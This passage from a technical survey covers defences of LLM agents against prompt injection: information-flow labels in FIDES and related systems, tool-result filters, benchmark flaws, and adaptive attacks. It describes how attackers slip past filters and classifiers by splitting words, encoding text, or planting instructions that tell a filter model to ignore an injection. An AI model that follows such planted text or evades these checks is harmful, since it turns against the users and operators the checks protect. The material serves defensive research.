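When a tool result arrives, FIDES compares each field's label with the context's. If the field's label is at or below the context's, FIDES shows the planner the field. Otherwise, it stores the field in memory and shows the planner only a variable name. Suppose only the company's staff can change the email address in Dana's record, but outsiders can edit the comments. FIDES would show its planner the address and a variable name such as `#lookup_0.comments`, while CaMeL's planner would see neither.

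If the context is already untrusted, FIDES shows the comment, because hiding it would no longer keep the context labelled as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues apply the same reasoning in Prudentia, their extension of FIDES. Once its planner has opened one untrusted variable without the user's endorsement, Prudentia opens all the others.

This rule is narrower than output minimization because it can leave irrelevant fields in the context if their labels are harmless. In their tests, Costa and colleagues also hid fields only if they were untrusted and relied on the policies to prevent secrets from leaking, so Dana's phone number would still enter the context if it were in a trusted field.

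When FIDES replaces a variable's name with the stored value just before a call, the value keeps its label. FIDES can therefore treat the decision to make a call as trusted even if an argument is untrusted, which a basic agent can't do. For example, a looser trusted-action policy could require a trusted recipient for a message but allow an untrusted body, such as the text of a web page.

The planner can learn about a variable's contents in two ways. The `inspect` tool puts the contents into the context and raises the context's label. The `query_llm` tool sends the variable to a quarantined model with a question and a required output type, such as yes or no, one item from a list, or text. For the restricted types, constrained decoding limits the quarantined model to tokens that fit the type.

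The answer goes into another variable, so the planner still has to inspect it. FIDES adds the output type to the answer's label, for example $((\text{untrusted, public}), \text{yes/no})$. A policy can then restrict an untrusted "yes" less than untrusted text.

### The calendar example

Costa and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks the agent to read the latest three emails and create a calendar event if there is a request for a meeting. Suppose one email proposes Friday at 3pm with Alice and Charlie. FIDES handles the task in five steps:

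1. The planner calls `read_emails(number=3)`, and FIDES stores the untrusted text as `#read_emails_0`.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request and requires a yes or no. FIDES stores the answer as `#query_llm_0`.
3. The planner inspects that variable and sees "yes".
4. The planner asks the quarantined model to extract the details in the format of a calendar event, which FIDES stores as `#query_llm_1`.
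5. The planner calls `set_event(#query_llm_1)`, and FIDES fills in the details.

If the answer in step 3 is "no", the planner stops there. A basic agent would read all three emails in step 1, so a malicious email could try to direct it to any of its tools. With FIDES, the emails influence the planner only through a yes-or-no answer. An attacker can control only whether there is an event, which is one bit of influence.

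The "yes" is still untrusted, though, so inspecting it taints the context, and the trusted-action policy would block step 5. To complete the task, the designer has to make an exception for yes-or-no answers and allow event details from an untrusted email. An attacker could then use a false email to add a false meeting to the calendar and choose its participants.

Garby and colleagues object that such exceptions are hard to audit, because nobody looking at a particular run can tell whether an admitted value was harmless or a leak. They also note that Costa and colleagues left this exception off in their evaluation, so the FIDES benchmark results don't measure how well it works.

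### How much a typed answer can carry

An answer with $N$ possible values can carry at most $\log_2 N$ bits. If the planner asks $k$ questions with $N$ possible answers each, there are $N^k$ possible sequences of answers, so the total capacity is $k \log_2 N$ bits.

| What the planner sees | Possible values | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 2 | 1 bit |
| One choice from eight options | 8 | 3 bits |
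| Twenty yes-or-no answers | about 1 million | 20 bits |
| Ten choices from eight options | about 1 billion | 30 bits |
| A 30-character name made of letters, digits and underscores | $63^{30}$ | about 179 bits |
| 100 tokens of free text, from a vocabulary of 100,000 | $10^{500}$ | about 1,661 bits |

A limit on each answer achieves little without a limit on the number of questions. A planner could copy a 128-bit encryption key by asking 128 yes-or-no questions about it. In FIDES, the join of two yes-or-no types is still yes-or-no, so twenty answers get the same type label as one. A designer who wants a total limit has to count the questions separately.

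A small capacity keeps an attacker's own text from reaching the planner, as the fixed categories in the dual-LLM pattern do, but capacity doesn't measure how much damage each option can do. Costa and colleagues suggest letting the quarantined model choose between scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding an email. That choice carries only about 1.6 bits, but it is enough for an attacker who wants the email forwarded. Similarly, a false "yes" to whether a manager has approved a payment uses one bit, however large the payment is.

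The same applies to secrets, since a single bit can reveal whether a medical test was positive. The limit covers only what the planner sees. In the calendar example, the event details never reach the planner, but they can still carry free text from the email into the calendar.

### Tasks that a planner can't do blind

Some tasks don't require the planner to see any tool results. To define them, let $D$ be the set of situations the agent might face, such as all the possible contents of a mailbox. For each situation $d$, let $A(d)$ be the set of action sequences that complete the task. A task is data-independent if at least one sequence works in every situation:

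$$\bigcap_{d \in D} A(d) \neq \varnothing$$

It is data-dependent if no single sequence does. Here, a variable name counts as the same argument whatever the variable contains.

Sending the latest three emails to a colleague on Slack is data-independent, because the planner can fetch the emails and pass them on as a variable. Sending a summary of them is also data-independent, because a quarantined model can write the summary. The calendar task is data-dependent, because whether the agent should create an event depends on what is in the mailbox.

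A planner that sees only variable names receives the same input in every situation, so it chooses the same sequence of actions. If it completes the task in every situation, that sequence must belong to every set $A(d)$, which makes the task data-independent. Such a planner can therefore complete a data-dependent task by luck in some situations, but not in all of them.

CaMeL can handle more tasks because its programs can branch on hidden values, but the planner has to write a branch for each case in advance. It can cover the presence or absence of a meeting request, but hardly everything a to-do list might contain. FIDES can reveal a short answer to the planner, which then chooses the next step.

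Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by this definition. About a fifth are data-dependent: 2 of 40 in workspace, 2 of 20 in travel, 7 of 16 in banking and 9 of 21 in Slack. In many banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions. A yes-or-no answer is not enough for this. Once the planner reads the file, the policies work as intended and block most of the banking tools, so the agent fails these tasks.

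### What explicit secrecy leaves out

Costa and colleagues show that label tracking with policy checks can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take any sequence of actions that the agent has carried out, and let the function $g$ describe its combined effect on stored data. Now compare two starting states, $d_1$ and $d_2$, that contain the same public data but may contain different secrets. Explicit secrecy requires the public data to match afterwards as well:

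$$d_1 =_{\text{public}} d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_{\text{public}} g(d_2)$$

In other words, if the agent had taken the same actions with different secrets, the public data would have ended up the same. This rules out copying a secret into a public place.

The definition holds the agent's actions fixed, so it ignores anything revealed by which actions the agent chooses. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a consultation in a shared calendar if a confidential test result is positive. The booking might not mention the test, but a colleague who knows of the arrangement could infer the result from it. Explicit secrecy still holds, because the same booking made after a negative result would look identical. The model also excludes timing and the size of network messages, either of which could reveal information to an observer.

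Noninterference, a stronger property, requires that nothing public, including which actions the agent takes, depends on a secret. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive for agents because it would essentially rule out any call that might change public data after a call that might read a secret. They chose explicit secrecy as a compromise, as did the designers of some earlier tools for tracking data on phones and in browsers.

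Other systems cover leaks through the choice of action. *SPA* (2026) tracks a label for the current position in the plan, so each action inside a branch inherits the label of the data that determined the branch. The consultation booking would inherit the secrecy of the test result, and a policy could block the booking.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and proved a form of noninterference for every program in it, with proofs checked by computer. Their theorem accounts for the randomness of language models, but a program can still leak information through whether it finishes. The language lets a programmer mark untrusted data as trusted, and a second theorem shows that this doesn't weaken the protection of secrets.

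### When labels spread to everything

During a long task, an agent will probably read something untrusted and something secret. Under the cautious rule, every later action then carries both labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the end point label explosion, where every piece of data carries every label and there is no reason to track them. Much of the research on information flow in agents tries to avoid this.

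In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how much a better arrangement of agents can help. Most of their experiments used tasks with 20 tool calls, some of which introduced sensitive data. An agent that received such data carried a sensitive label from then on. The researchers measured the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran under a sensitive label.

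Dividing the work among more agents reduced the share of affected calls, and so did giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents. Direct links between agents also helped, because data no longer passed through agents that didn't need it, but the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Labels still spread when every agent could send its results directly to the agents that needed them. The simulation used no language model, and a real policy would allow some of the affected calls, so the figures don't measure how many tasks would fail in practice.

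#### Finer labels and human exceptions

FIDES reduces the spread by labelling individual fields instead of whole results. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reduces it by using subagents, agents that work for the main planner. A subagent can read untrusted data without affecting the planner's label, which rises only if the planner reads the subagent's answer. Unlike a quarantined model, the subagent may also call tools, because the system checks the labels on its calls too.

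Field labels help little with free text, because one paragraph may combine material from several sources. A system could label text by the message or website it came from, but the boundaries between sources are lost once a model rewrites the text.

Prudentia can ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which marks it as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten jobs, each of which needs a consequential tool call. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten jobs without asking for approval of each call. This is less tiresome for the user, but the endorsement covers the whole email, including any planted instruction that the user overlooks. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar exception for secrets because whether to disclose something depends on the situation. Prudentia instead asks the user about each call that would disclose a secret.

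#### Regenerating the answer from less

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) proposes finding a subset of the context that produces a response about as useful as the original, then generating the response again from that subset alone. If a planner has read ten documents but needs only two trusted ones, the new response can be labeled trusted. The method minimizes tool output after the model has read it, which allows a less restrictive label.

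The label has a sound basis because the model that writes the final response never reads the documents left out. Those documents could still influence which subset the method chooses, so a small leak may remain. In the journal version, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) compared the method with asking a model to predict the label, and their method assigned a looser label in more than 85% of cases.

#### Measuring actual influence

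Another approach keeps the full context but tries to measure which parts the model used. *GIF* (2026) makes small changes to the numerical representation of a passage and measures how much the probabilities of the model's possible outputs shift. If they barely shift, it treats the passage as having little influence.

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that this approach is weak when a model is almost certain of its answer, because small changes then hardly affect the probabilities, even if the passage determined the answer. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was this certain for about one in five outputs, where the alternatives had a combined probability below 1%.

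Xu and colleagues' own tool, Sightline, uses attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier parts of its text. A model can attend to a passage without using it, so they trained a classifier on examples labelled by whether the output reflected the input. They then set the classifier's threshold to keep the rate of missed influences below a chosen limit.

Sightline was tested on 120 tool-calling steps from an AgentDojo agent under attack. It removed half of the unnecessary labels with a miss rate of 3.9%, and none of the 34 calls that carried out an attack got past an integrity policy. However, 34 calls are too few to rule out a miss rate of several percent. The limit on misses also assumes that future calls resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and an attacker can write text that breaks this assumption.

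#### NeuroTaint

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's records after a run to determine whether untrusted data influenced a sensitive tool call. It first looks for the data in the call's arguments. It adds a unique marker to each tool result and checks whether the marker appears later. It also looks for shared wording and compares the meaning of the texts to detect paraphrases. For long documents, it repeats the comparison passage by passage.

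An instruction can change which tool an agent calls without any of the instruction's words appearing in the call's arguments. If the text comparisons find no match, NeuroTaint replaces the suspect tool result with a neutral placeholder, such as a message that the search found nothing. It then asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call. NeuroTaint also saves labels with anything the agent stores in memory, so it can connect a document from Monday with a report the agent writes on Thursday.

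Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint and a FIDES-style baseline on TaintBench, their own benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios were designed so that untrusted data would influence the sensitive call. The F1 score in the last row combines the share of real influences found with the share of alarms that were correct, and its maximum is 1.

| Result on TaintBench | NeuroTaint | FIDES baseline |
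|---|---|---|
| Real influences found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| F1 score | 0.928 | 0.522 |

The baseline's false alarms illustrate label spread. It treats a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as strong evidence of influence, so it often raised an alarm when the agent had not used the data. NeuroTaint raised no alarm in most of these cases. Its misses mostly involved heavily paraphrased text.

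Of the baseline's 92 misses, 40 came from four of the 20 frameworks. It raised no alarms on those four, which may be due to how the researchers connected it to them. The two systems scored almost the same on two older benchmarks that label unsafe actions instead of influence.

NeuroTaint's recall, the share of real influences it finds, was 93.5% with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent but 54.7% with the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. Cai and colleagues suggest that stronger models often refuse to act on the planted text, so there is less influence to find. TaintBench still counts those scenarios as misses because its labels are based on the influence each scenario was meant to produce.

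NeuroTaint can't prevent an attack, because it works only after the run. Using its judgments to remove labels during a run would be risky, since it missed 13 of the 200 real influences even in its best test. The model that judges whether a call would have happened anyway also reads the original untrusted text, so an attacker could try to mislead it with a planted instruction.

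## Benchmark tests of filters on tool results

A filter removes part of a tool result before the agent reads it, whereas labels and policies limit what the agent can do after untrusted text arrives. Because the agent otherwise runs as usual, developers can add a filter to an existing agent fairly easily. Against fixed attacks, the best filters bring attack success rates close to zero, though with most of them the agent completes fewer tasks. Attacks refined against a particular filter succeed much more often.

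### Extracting only the expected data

Yu and colleagues ran the most direct test of output minimization on a security benchmark. In their method, Tool Result Parsing, a model lists the data it expects before a tool call and then extracts only that data from the result. They prompt the model to request as little as possible, to enter "None" for anything it can't find and not to invent values. The model also applies the format limits itself, so no ordinary code checks that an extracted email address is an email address.

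Extraction protects less when the agent needs free text, such as the body of an email to summarise. For these cases, Yu and colleagues added a second module, which shows the tool result to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the module returns the text to the model, which has to remove the words that caused the call.

They tested both modules on AgentDojo with three open-weight models and three fixed attacks. The table gives the results for the strongest attack, a planted message that claims to come from the user.

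| Model | Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 61.86% | 56.27% | 26.45% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Extraction | 54.64% | 54.27% | 4.53% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Free-text check | 53.61% | 53.32% | 2.42% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Extraction, then check | 48.45% | 52.37% | 0.53% |
| llama-3.1-70b | None | 49.48% | 35.09% | 22.23% |
| llama-3.1-70b | Extraction | 38.14% | 33.40% | 1.69% |
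| llama-3.1-70b | Free-text check | 32.99% | 35.09% | 2.32% |
| llama-3.1-70b | Extraction, then check | 28.87% | 26.03% | 0.00% |
| qwen3-32b | None | 83.51% | 65.96% | 29.82% |
| qwen3-32b | Extraction | 63.92% | 58.80% | 2.00% |
| qwen3-32b | Free-text check | 42.27% | 57.85% | 2.11% |
| qwen3-32b | Extraction, then check | 45.36% | 47.42% | 0.11% |

With gpt-oss-120b, extraction alone reduced the attack success rate from 26.45% to 4.53%, and adding the second module reduced it to 0.53%. The paper's headline averages are less informative than these figures because they include the condition without an attack as a success rate of zero.

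The modules substantially reduced task completion when there was no attack. Of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, qwen3-32b completed 81 undefended, 62 with extraction and 44 with both modules. The numbers were 60, 53 and 47 for gpt-oss-120b, and 48, 37 and 28 for llama-3.1-70b. Yu and colleagues attribute the losses to mistakes in the extra processing. The model also has to specify which data it needs before it sees the result, so it won't request unexpected information, such as a note that Dana is on leave.

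The free-text check caused an especially large drop in task completion for qwen3-32b, which completed only 41 tasks with that module alone. According to Yu and colleagues, the model often misclassified harmless data as an attempt to trigger a tool and deleted information the task needed.

They expect extraction to improve as models get better at reasoning, because qwen3-32b completed more tasks with it than the other two models did. But qwen3-32b also lost the most tasks, 19 compared with 7 for gpt-oss-120b. Three models are too few to show whether models that reason better will lose more tasks or fewer.

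Part of the difficulty is that an extracting model may have too little information about the task. In a variant of the method, the model receives the whole conversation as well as the tool result. With this change, qwen3-32b completed 70 tasks instead of 62, but llama-3.1-70b completed 25 instead of 37, apparently because the extra text confused it. The attack success rate fell slightly for all three models.

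Even when every case included an attack, the undefended agents did at least as well on the user's tasks as the filtered ones. Undefended qwen3-32b completed 65.96% of them, compared with 47.42% with both modules. The filters therefore prevented harm but didn't help the agents complete tasks that the attacks would have disrupted. With both modules, gpt-oss-120b did better under attack than without one, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that the defence helps once there is something to remove. However, its scores with and without attacks also average over different mixes of tasks, because settings with more injection tasks count for more under attack.

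AgentDojo includes a tool filter, which uses a model to choose the tools a task needs before the agent starts and withholds the rest. It is cheaper to run than extraction and came close to matching it with gpt-oss-120b, where it allowed 5.69% of attacks and did not reduce task completion. With the other two models, it allowed three to four times as many attacks as extraction. Its effect on task completion also varies widely. In *AgentSentry* (2026), the tool filter stopped every attack on one model, but that model completed only 9.44% of user tasks under attack.

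### Removing suspected injections

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested two filters that they compare to network firewalls. In the "sanitizer", a language model receives the user's task and a tool result, and rewrites the result to remove anything that looks like a prompt injection. The "minimizer" removes details from the arguments that the agent sends to a tool.

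The minimizer doesn't reduce what the agent reads, despite its name. The sanitizer only partly minimizes output, because it is prompted to keep personal and sensitive information, such as Dana's phone number and home address. Its results provide evidence about removing hostile text, but little evidence about the other benefits of returning less.

The table compares GPT-4o's performance with no defence and with the sanitizer. Agent Security Bench covers ten kinds of work, such as finance and online shopping. τ-bench has longer conversational tasks, to which the researchers added attempts to steal data.

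| Benchmark | Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 83.02% | 50.01% | 57.69% |
| AgentDojo | Sanitizer | 74.09% | 69.15% | 0.00% |
| Agent Security Bench | None | 72.83% | 68.75% | 67.50% |
| Agent Security Bench | Sanitizer | 64.25% | 63.42% | 16.33% |
| τ-bench | None | 51.73% | 47.40% | 56.09% |
| τ-bench | Sanitizer | 59.09% | 63.91% | 0.00% |

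The sanitizer stopped every attack on AgentDojo and τ-bench. When it was used with three open-weight models on AgentDojo, a related attack succeeded in less than 0.6% of cases. Many of the attacks that still succeeded on Agent Security Bench were requests for actions that look harmless, and the benchmark counts any use of an attacker's tool as a successful attack.

On AgentDojo, the sanitizer reduced benign utility by about 9 percentage points. The paper's breakdown by setting lists a lower benign utility with the sanitizer, 67.68%, which would make the loss about 15 points. To find the cause, Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that the agent failed more often with the sanitizer. In two, the sanitizer had deleted something the agent needed. In the other seven, the agent still had the information but made a mistake. The researchers attributed these mistakes to ordinary variation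 between runs.

That explanation is incomplete, because random variation should help about as many tasks as it harms. The sanitizer may have made some results harder to use while keeping the facts. But the margins of error are about 5 points, so the true loss could be smaller. On τ-bench, benign utility rose by 7 points with the sanitizer, and it is unclear why.

The minimizer alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 57.69% to 18.15%. A hijacked agent can still make the call the attacker wants, but the call may no longer contain the stolen data. The sanitizer alone had already reduced the attack success rate to zero, so adding the minimizer gave no further protection against attacks in this test, and benign utility fell to 58.41%.

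#### Time and tokens

The sanitizer has to write a clean copy of every tool result. On AgentDojo, the mean number of tokens the models wrote per task rose from 303 to 1,675. The mean number they read fell from 3,764 to 2,036, according to the paper. This fall is hard to explain, because the sanitizer reads each result and the agent then reads the copy.

The running times fit the expected pattern better. GPT-4o took 511 seconds to run the AgentDojo tasks without a defence and 1,697 seconds with the sanitizer. On tasks with attacks, the sanitizer increased the time from 5,918 to 20,811 seconds. It was still about 2.5 times as fast as CaMeL on the banking and Slack cases with attacks.

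### Removing every instruction to an AI system

The filters so far depend on language models that can follow instructions. In *CommandSans*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small classifier (279 million parameters) that can't follow instructions. It marks the tokens in a tool result that are part of an instruction to an AI system, and CommandSans deletes those tokens and passes on the rest.

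Das and colleagues start from the principle that data shouldn't contain any commands for an AI system, so the CommandSans classifier doesn't have to decide whether an instruction is malicious. It leaves instructions to people, such as an email asking its reader to send in some documents, but should remove a sentence telling the reader's email assistant to forward bank statements.

The classifier was trained on 4,000 harmless samples in which GPT-4 had marked such instructions. A second version was also trained on about 5,000 synthetic tool results containing injections, with random characters added to some of the text. The table shows the second version's results on AgentDojo.

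| Model | Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 69.07% | 46.89% | 34.67% |
| GPT-4o | CommandSans | 77.32% | 63.75% | 3.48% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | 88.66% | 82.09% | 4.95% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | CommandSans | 84.54% | 79.03% | 0.74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 79.38% | 64.59% | 16.02% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CommandSans | 74.23% | 59.01% | 0.84% |

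Das and colleagues describe the filter's effect on utility as insignificant. Without an attack, GPT-4o gained 8 points of utility, while the other two models lost 4 to 5. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the filter prevented about four successful attacks per hundred cases, but the model completed about three fewer tasks under attack. The filter may still be worth using, because one successful attack can do far more damage than one failed task. But the case for it weakens as models get better at resisting attacks on their own, and all three models are now old.

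What the classifier was trained to recognise made a large difference. Das and colleagues trained a similar classifier to recognise malicious injections instead of all instructions to an AI. It let 21.92% of attacks through with GPT-4o and had no effect with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A conventional detector, which stops the agent whenever it flags a tool result, let no attacks through, but all three models completed fewer than 10% of their tasks with it.

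CommandSans did less well on BIPIA, a benchmark that hides varied instructions in emails, tables, news and code. With GPT-4o, the original version reduced attack success from 57.1% to 13.8%. The second version reduced it only to 26.5%, so the extra training that helped on AgentDojo hurt here. Neither version helped much on questions about code, where about a third of attacks succeeded with or without the filter. CommandSans removed the instructions there but left malicious code behind.

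Another test measured how much CommandSans damages the text it filters. After it removed injected instructions from 992 samples, about 82% exactly matched the original clean text. Most of the differences were small by other measures of similarity, but even a small deletion could matter in an account number or a contract. *PARSE* (2026) suggests, without having measured it, that a classifier of this kind might mistake legal or financial wording, such as "shall", for instructions.

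*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) lists four prototypes from 2026 that inspect tool results before the agent reads them. One is Token-Flow Firewall, whose designers report an attack success rate of 12.5% and say that 97.4% of harmless cases pass. The agent may still fail the task after a harmless case passes the filter, so the 97.4% figure can't be compared with benign utility.

### Faults in the benchmarks

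Some of these results reflect faults in the benchmarks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found two faults in AgentDojo. In some tasks, the injected text replaces information that the agent needs. For example, one user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the attack overwrites the amount and account number. The agent then can't pay the bill even if it ignores the attacker, and the benchmark still counts this as a failure under attack.

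The other fault is in how AgentDojo checks the outcome. In one Slack task, the agent has to send Alice a summary of an article, and the task passes only if her inbox contains exactly one new message. If the attack also makes the agent send Alice a message, the task fails even when the summary arrives.

Correcting such cases raised undefended GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.87% to 72.19%. With the sanitizer, the corrected score was 72.59%, so the sanitizer's apparent benefit fell from about 7 points to 0.4. With Llama 3.3 70B, the sanitizer reduced the corrected score from 57.92% to 48.67%. It still stopped nearly all the fixed attacks, but there is less evidence that it helps agents finish their work while under attack.

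Agent Security Bench has a more serious fault. Its agents first plan a task in steps and choose tools for each step. The benchmark then adds the attacker's tool to every step, even if the agent didn't choose it, and counts an attack as successful when the agent uses that tool. Much of the measured success therefore comes from the benchmark adding the tool, not from the injected text.

When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate for GPT-4o fell from 67.50%, the rate with no defence, to 9.25%. They give the original rate as 73.58%, but their detailed results list that figure for an agent with a simple defence, which marks tool results with special characters. The rate for Llama 3.3 70B fell much less, from 62.58% to 52.92%, so the fault doesn't explain most of that model's failures.

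After the correction, the sanitizer looks less worthwhile for GPT-4o. It reduced attack success from 9.25% to 2.58%, but it also reduced benign utility from 72.83% to 64.25%. For Llama 3.3 70B, it reduced attack success from 52.92% to 7.25%, and benign utility fell by less than 3 points.

The utility figures from Agent Security Bench are also flawed. Its tools return fixed text whatever the agent asks, and the benchmark checks only whether the agent called the right tools. Llama 3.3 70B scored 100% by calling every available tool at every step. An agent can also get full marks if it calls tools in an order that makes no sense, such as sending a payment before checking the balance.

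Das and colleagues used the same benchmark but counted an attack as successful if CommandSans failed to remove the injected text properly. By this measure, no attacks on GPT-4o succeeded against the second version of CommandSans. This result isn't comparable with the sanitizer's 16.33%, which measures what the agent did rather than what remained in the text.

A third benchmark, InjecAgent, does not measure whether agents complete their tasks, so a filter that deleted every tool result would score well. The sanitizer reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o in this benchmark from 8.3% to 0.3%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend against using InjecAgent or Agent Security Bench in future evaluations, and offer their corrected version of AgentDojo instead.

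### Attacks refined against a filter

The most important weakness of the near-zero figures is that the attacks were fixed, whereas real attackers can reword an attack that fails. *The Framing Gap* (2026) shows how much rewording can matter, even without a filter. GPT-4o refused every openly worded attempt to make it reveal a secret, but the most effective rewordings of the same request succeeded every time. An attacker who tried three of the reworded versions had about a 96% chance of success.

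Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested their sanitizer with a three-stage attack in AgentDojo's Slack setting. They began with a standard AgentDojo attack. Where it failed, they tried seven prepared disguises, and where those failed, a language model rewrote the attack over ten rounds. They told this model how the defence worked and gave it the defence's response to each attempt.

| Defence | Standard attack | Added by prepared disguises | Added by ten rounds of rewriting | Total attack success |
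|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |

PromptArmor also uses a language model to find injections in tool results, but it deletes the matching passages instead of rewriting the whole result. Its published attack success rate on AgentDojo was 0.47%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues think the sanitizer resisted attacks better than PromptArmor because it writes a new copy of the result. They describe the sanitizer's losses before the last stage as modest, though the prepared disguises alone raised its attack success rate from zero to 12.5%.

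The 30% total comes from only one setting, where undefended agents are especially vulnerable, so testing the other settings might give a lower figure. But ten rounds is not many, and an attacker with more time or human help might do better.

Das and colleagues tested the CommandSans filter against security experts, who had the source code of a simple email agent but not the weights of the trained classifier. The experts could see which parts of each malicious email the filter removed, and then try again. 34.37% of attempts succeeded without the filter and 2.82% with it. The experts got past the filter either by breaking up words so that the classifier no longer recognised them or by presenting the attacker's goal without a direct command.

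Das and colleagues then retrained the classifier, and the rate fell to 1.69%. However, they tested it on attacks that people had written against the older version. The retrained classifier blocks the known attacks that broke up words, but nobody had the chance to look for new weaknesses in it.

The rates for CommandSans and the sanitizer also measure different things. The 2.82% is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, whereas the 30% is the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be:

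$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p = 0.0282$ and 50 attempts, this gives about 76%. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from their failures and some are better at this than others. The calculation still shows why a low rate per attempt is of limited reassurance if an attacker can keep sending emails.

A larger study suggests that classifiers remain vulnerable to persistent attackers. Nasr and colleagues refined attacks against 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Four of the 12 are detectors that judge whether a text contains an attack, and three of these use small classifiers similar to the one in CommandSans. The automated attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. None of the 12 defences extracts data from tool results or rewrites them.

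The attack program had access to each detector's confidence score, which an outside attacker usually doesn't. Human participants, who had less information, also got past the detectors many times. On a selected set of cases, the program succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants as a group succeeded in every case.

One of the other defences, MELON, resembles the free-text check in Tool Result Parsing. It runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and looks for tool calls that occur in both runs. Such calls don't depend on the user's request, so they probably came from the tool result. Nasr and colleagues' attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about this method and 95% of the time when the attacker knew about it. The successful attacks affected the agent during its real task but not during the second run. The free-text check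 could fail in the same way, because it also tests a model's response to the text separately from the agent's real task.

Yu and colleagues tested only fixed attacks, so their 0.53% is best read as a result for those attacks. Extraction may make an attacker's work harder than detection does, because the hostile text has to pass through as one of the requested values, but only an adaptive test could show how much harder. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about defences that check tool calls instead of text. The published rates for those defences also come from attacks that researchers chose before the defences existed.

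### How hostile text steers a filter

A filter that uses a language model can itself be attacked by prompt injection. Das and colleagues call this a second-order attack and demonstrated it on GPT-4 with the prompt they had used to label their training data. The hostile text contained an instruction to overlook part of the message, and GPT-4 returned the message with the real injection unmarked.

The sanitizer failed in related ways in two of Bhagwatkar and colleagues' examples. In one, it removed an obvious attack but kept a second one because that one claimed to be a verified request from the user. In the other, the attack was in an unusual encoding. The sanitizer reported that it had removed the strange characters, but it had actually translated them into plain English, and the agent followed the translated instruction.

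Extraction has the same weakness. In Tool Result Parsing, the model that extracts the data also checks its format, so an attack that misleads the model may defeat both steps.

A small classifier such as CommandSans only labels tokens, so it can't follow an instruction to ignore an attack. It can still mislabel tokens, though, and an attacker can search for text that causes these mistakes, as the experts did when they broke up words.

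### Selecting fields with ordinary code

No comment in Dana's record can steer ordinary code in this way if the code returns only fields chosen before the call. This protection holds however many times the attacker tries and however well they know the system. But if the agent chooses the fields, an earlier tool result could already have misled it.

The code also needs tool output with explicit fields to select from. *ToolHazard* (2026) found that attacks succeeded substantially more often when tools returned free text than when they returned the same kind of output in a structured format, such as JSON or YAML. The likely reason is that explicit fields make it clearer to the model where the data begins and ends.

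However, structure is a weak boundary when only a model interprets it. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks that put punctuation inside a value so that a model misreads where the value ends. Removing the punctuation reduced these attacks but caused a large loss of utility, because web addresses and file paths contain the same characters. A program that parses the data by exact rules wouldn't misread where a value ends, so it should select the fields before the result becomes text in the model's context.

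Several designs use a model to interpret the text and ordinary code to limit the answer. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), the model that reads untrusted data can pass on values such as numbers and true-or-false answers, but no free text. Any lists must be short, because an attacker might otherwise encode a message as a long series of numbers. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) applies similar limits to agents that browse the web. The agent must specify a minimum and maximum for every number and a list of options for every choice.

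As with the typed answers in FIDES, a steered model can still give a false answer but can't pass on the attacker's own text. The web design requires user approval when a task needs free text, such as a contributor's full name. The user sees the question, the untrusted text and the proposed answer, and can edit the answer before the agent receives it.

*CapLite* (2026) adds a check on where a value came from. Its planner decides which calls will change or send anything before it reads any tool result, and leaves gaps for values it doesn't yet know. To fill those gaps, CapLite later looks in the tool results for values of the right type. For a sensitive field such as a destination, ordinary code accepts only values that appear in the user's request.

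Like a CaMeL policy that accepts only trusted recipients, this check would block an attacker's address, and apparently also Dana's real address if the user had typed only her name. CapLite also uses a tool's name and description to classify it as reading or changing data, and blocks any tool it can't classify. Both rules keep the agent from completing some tasks, but hostile text can't override their decisions.

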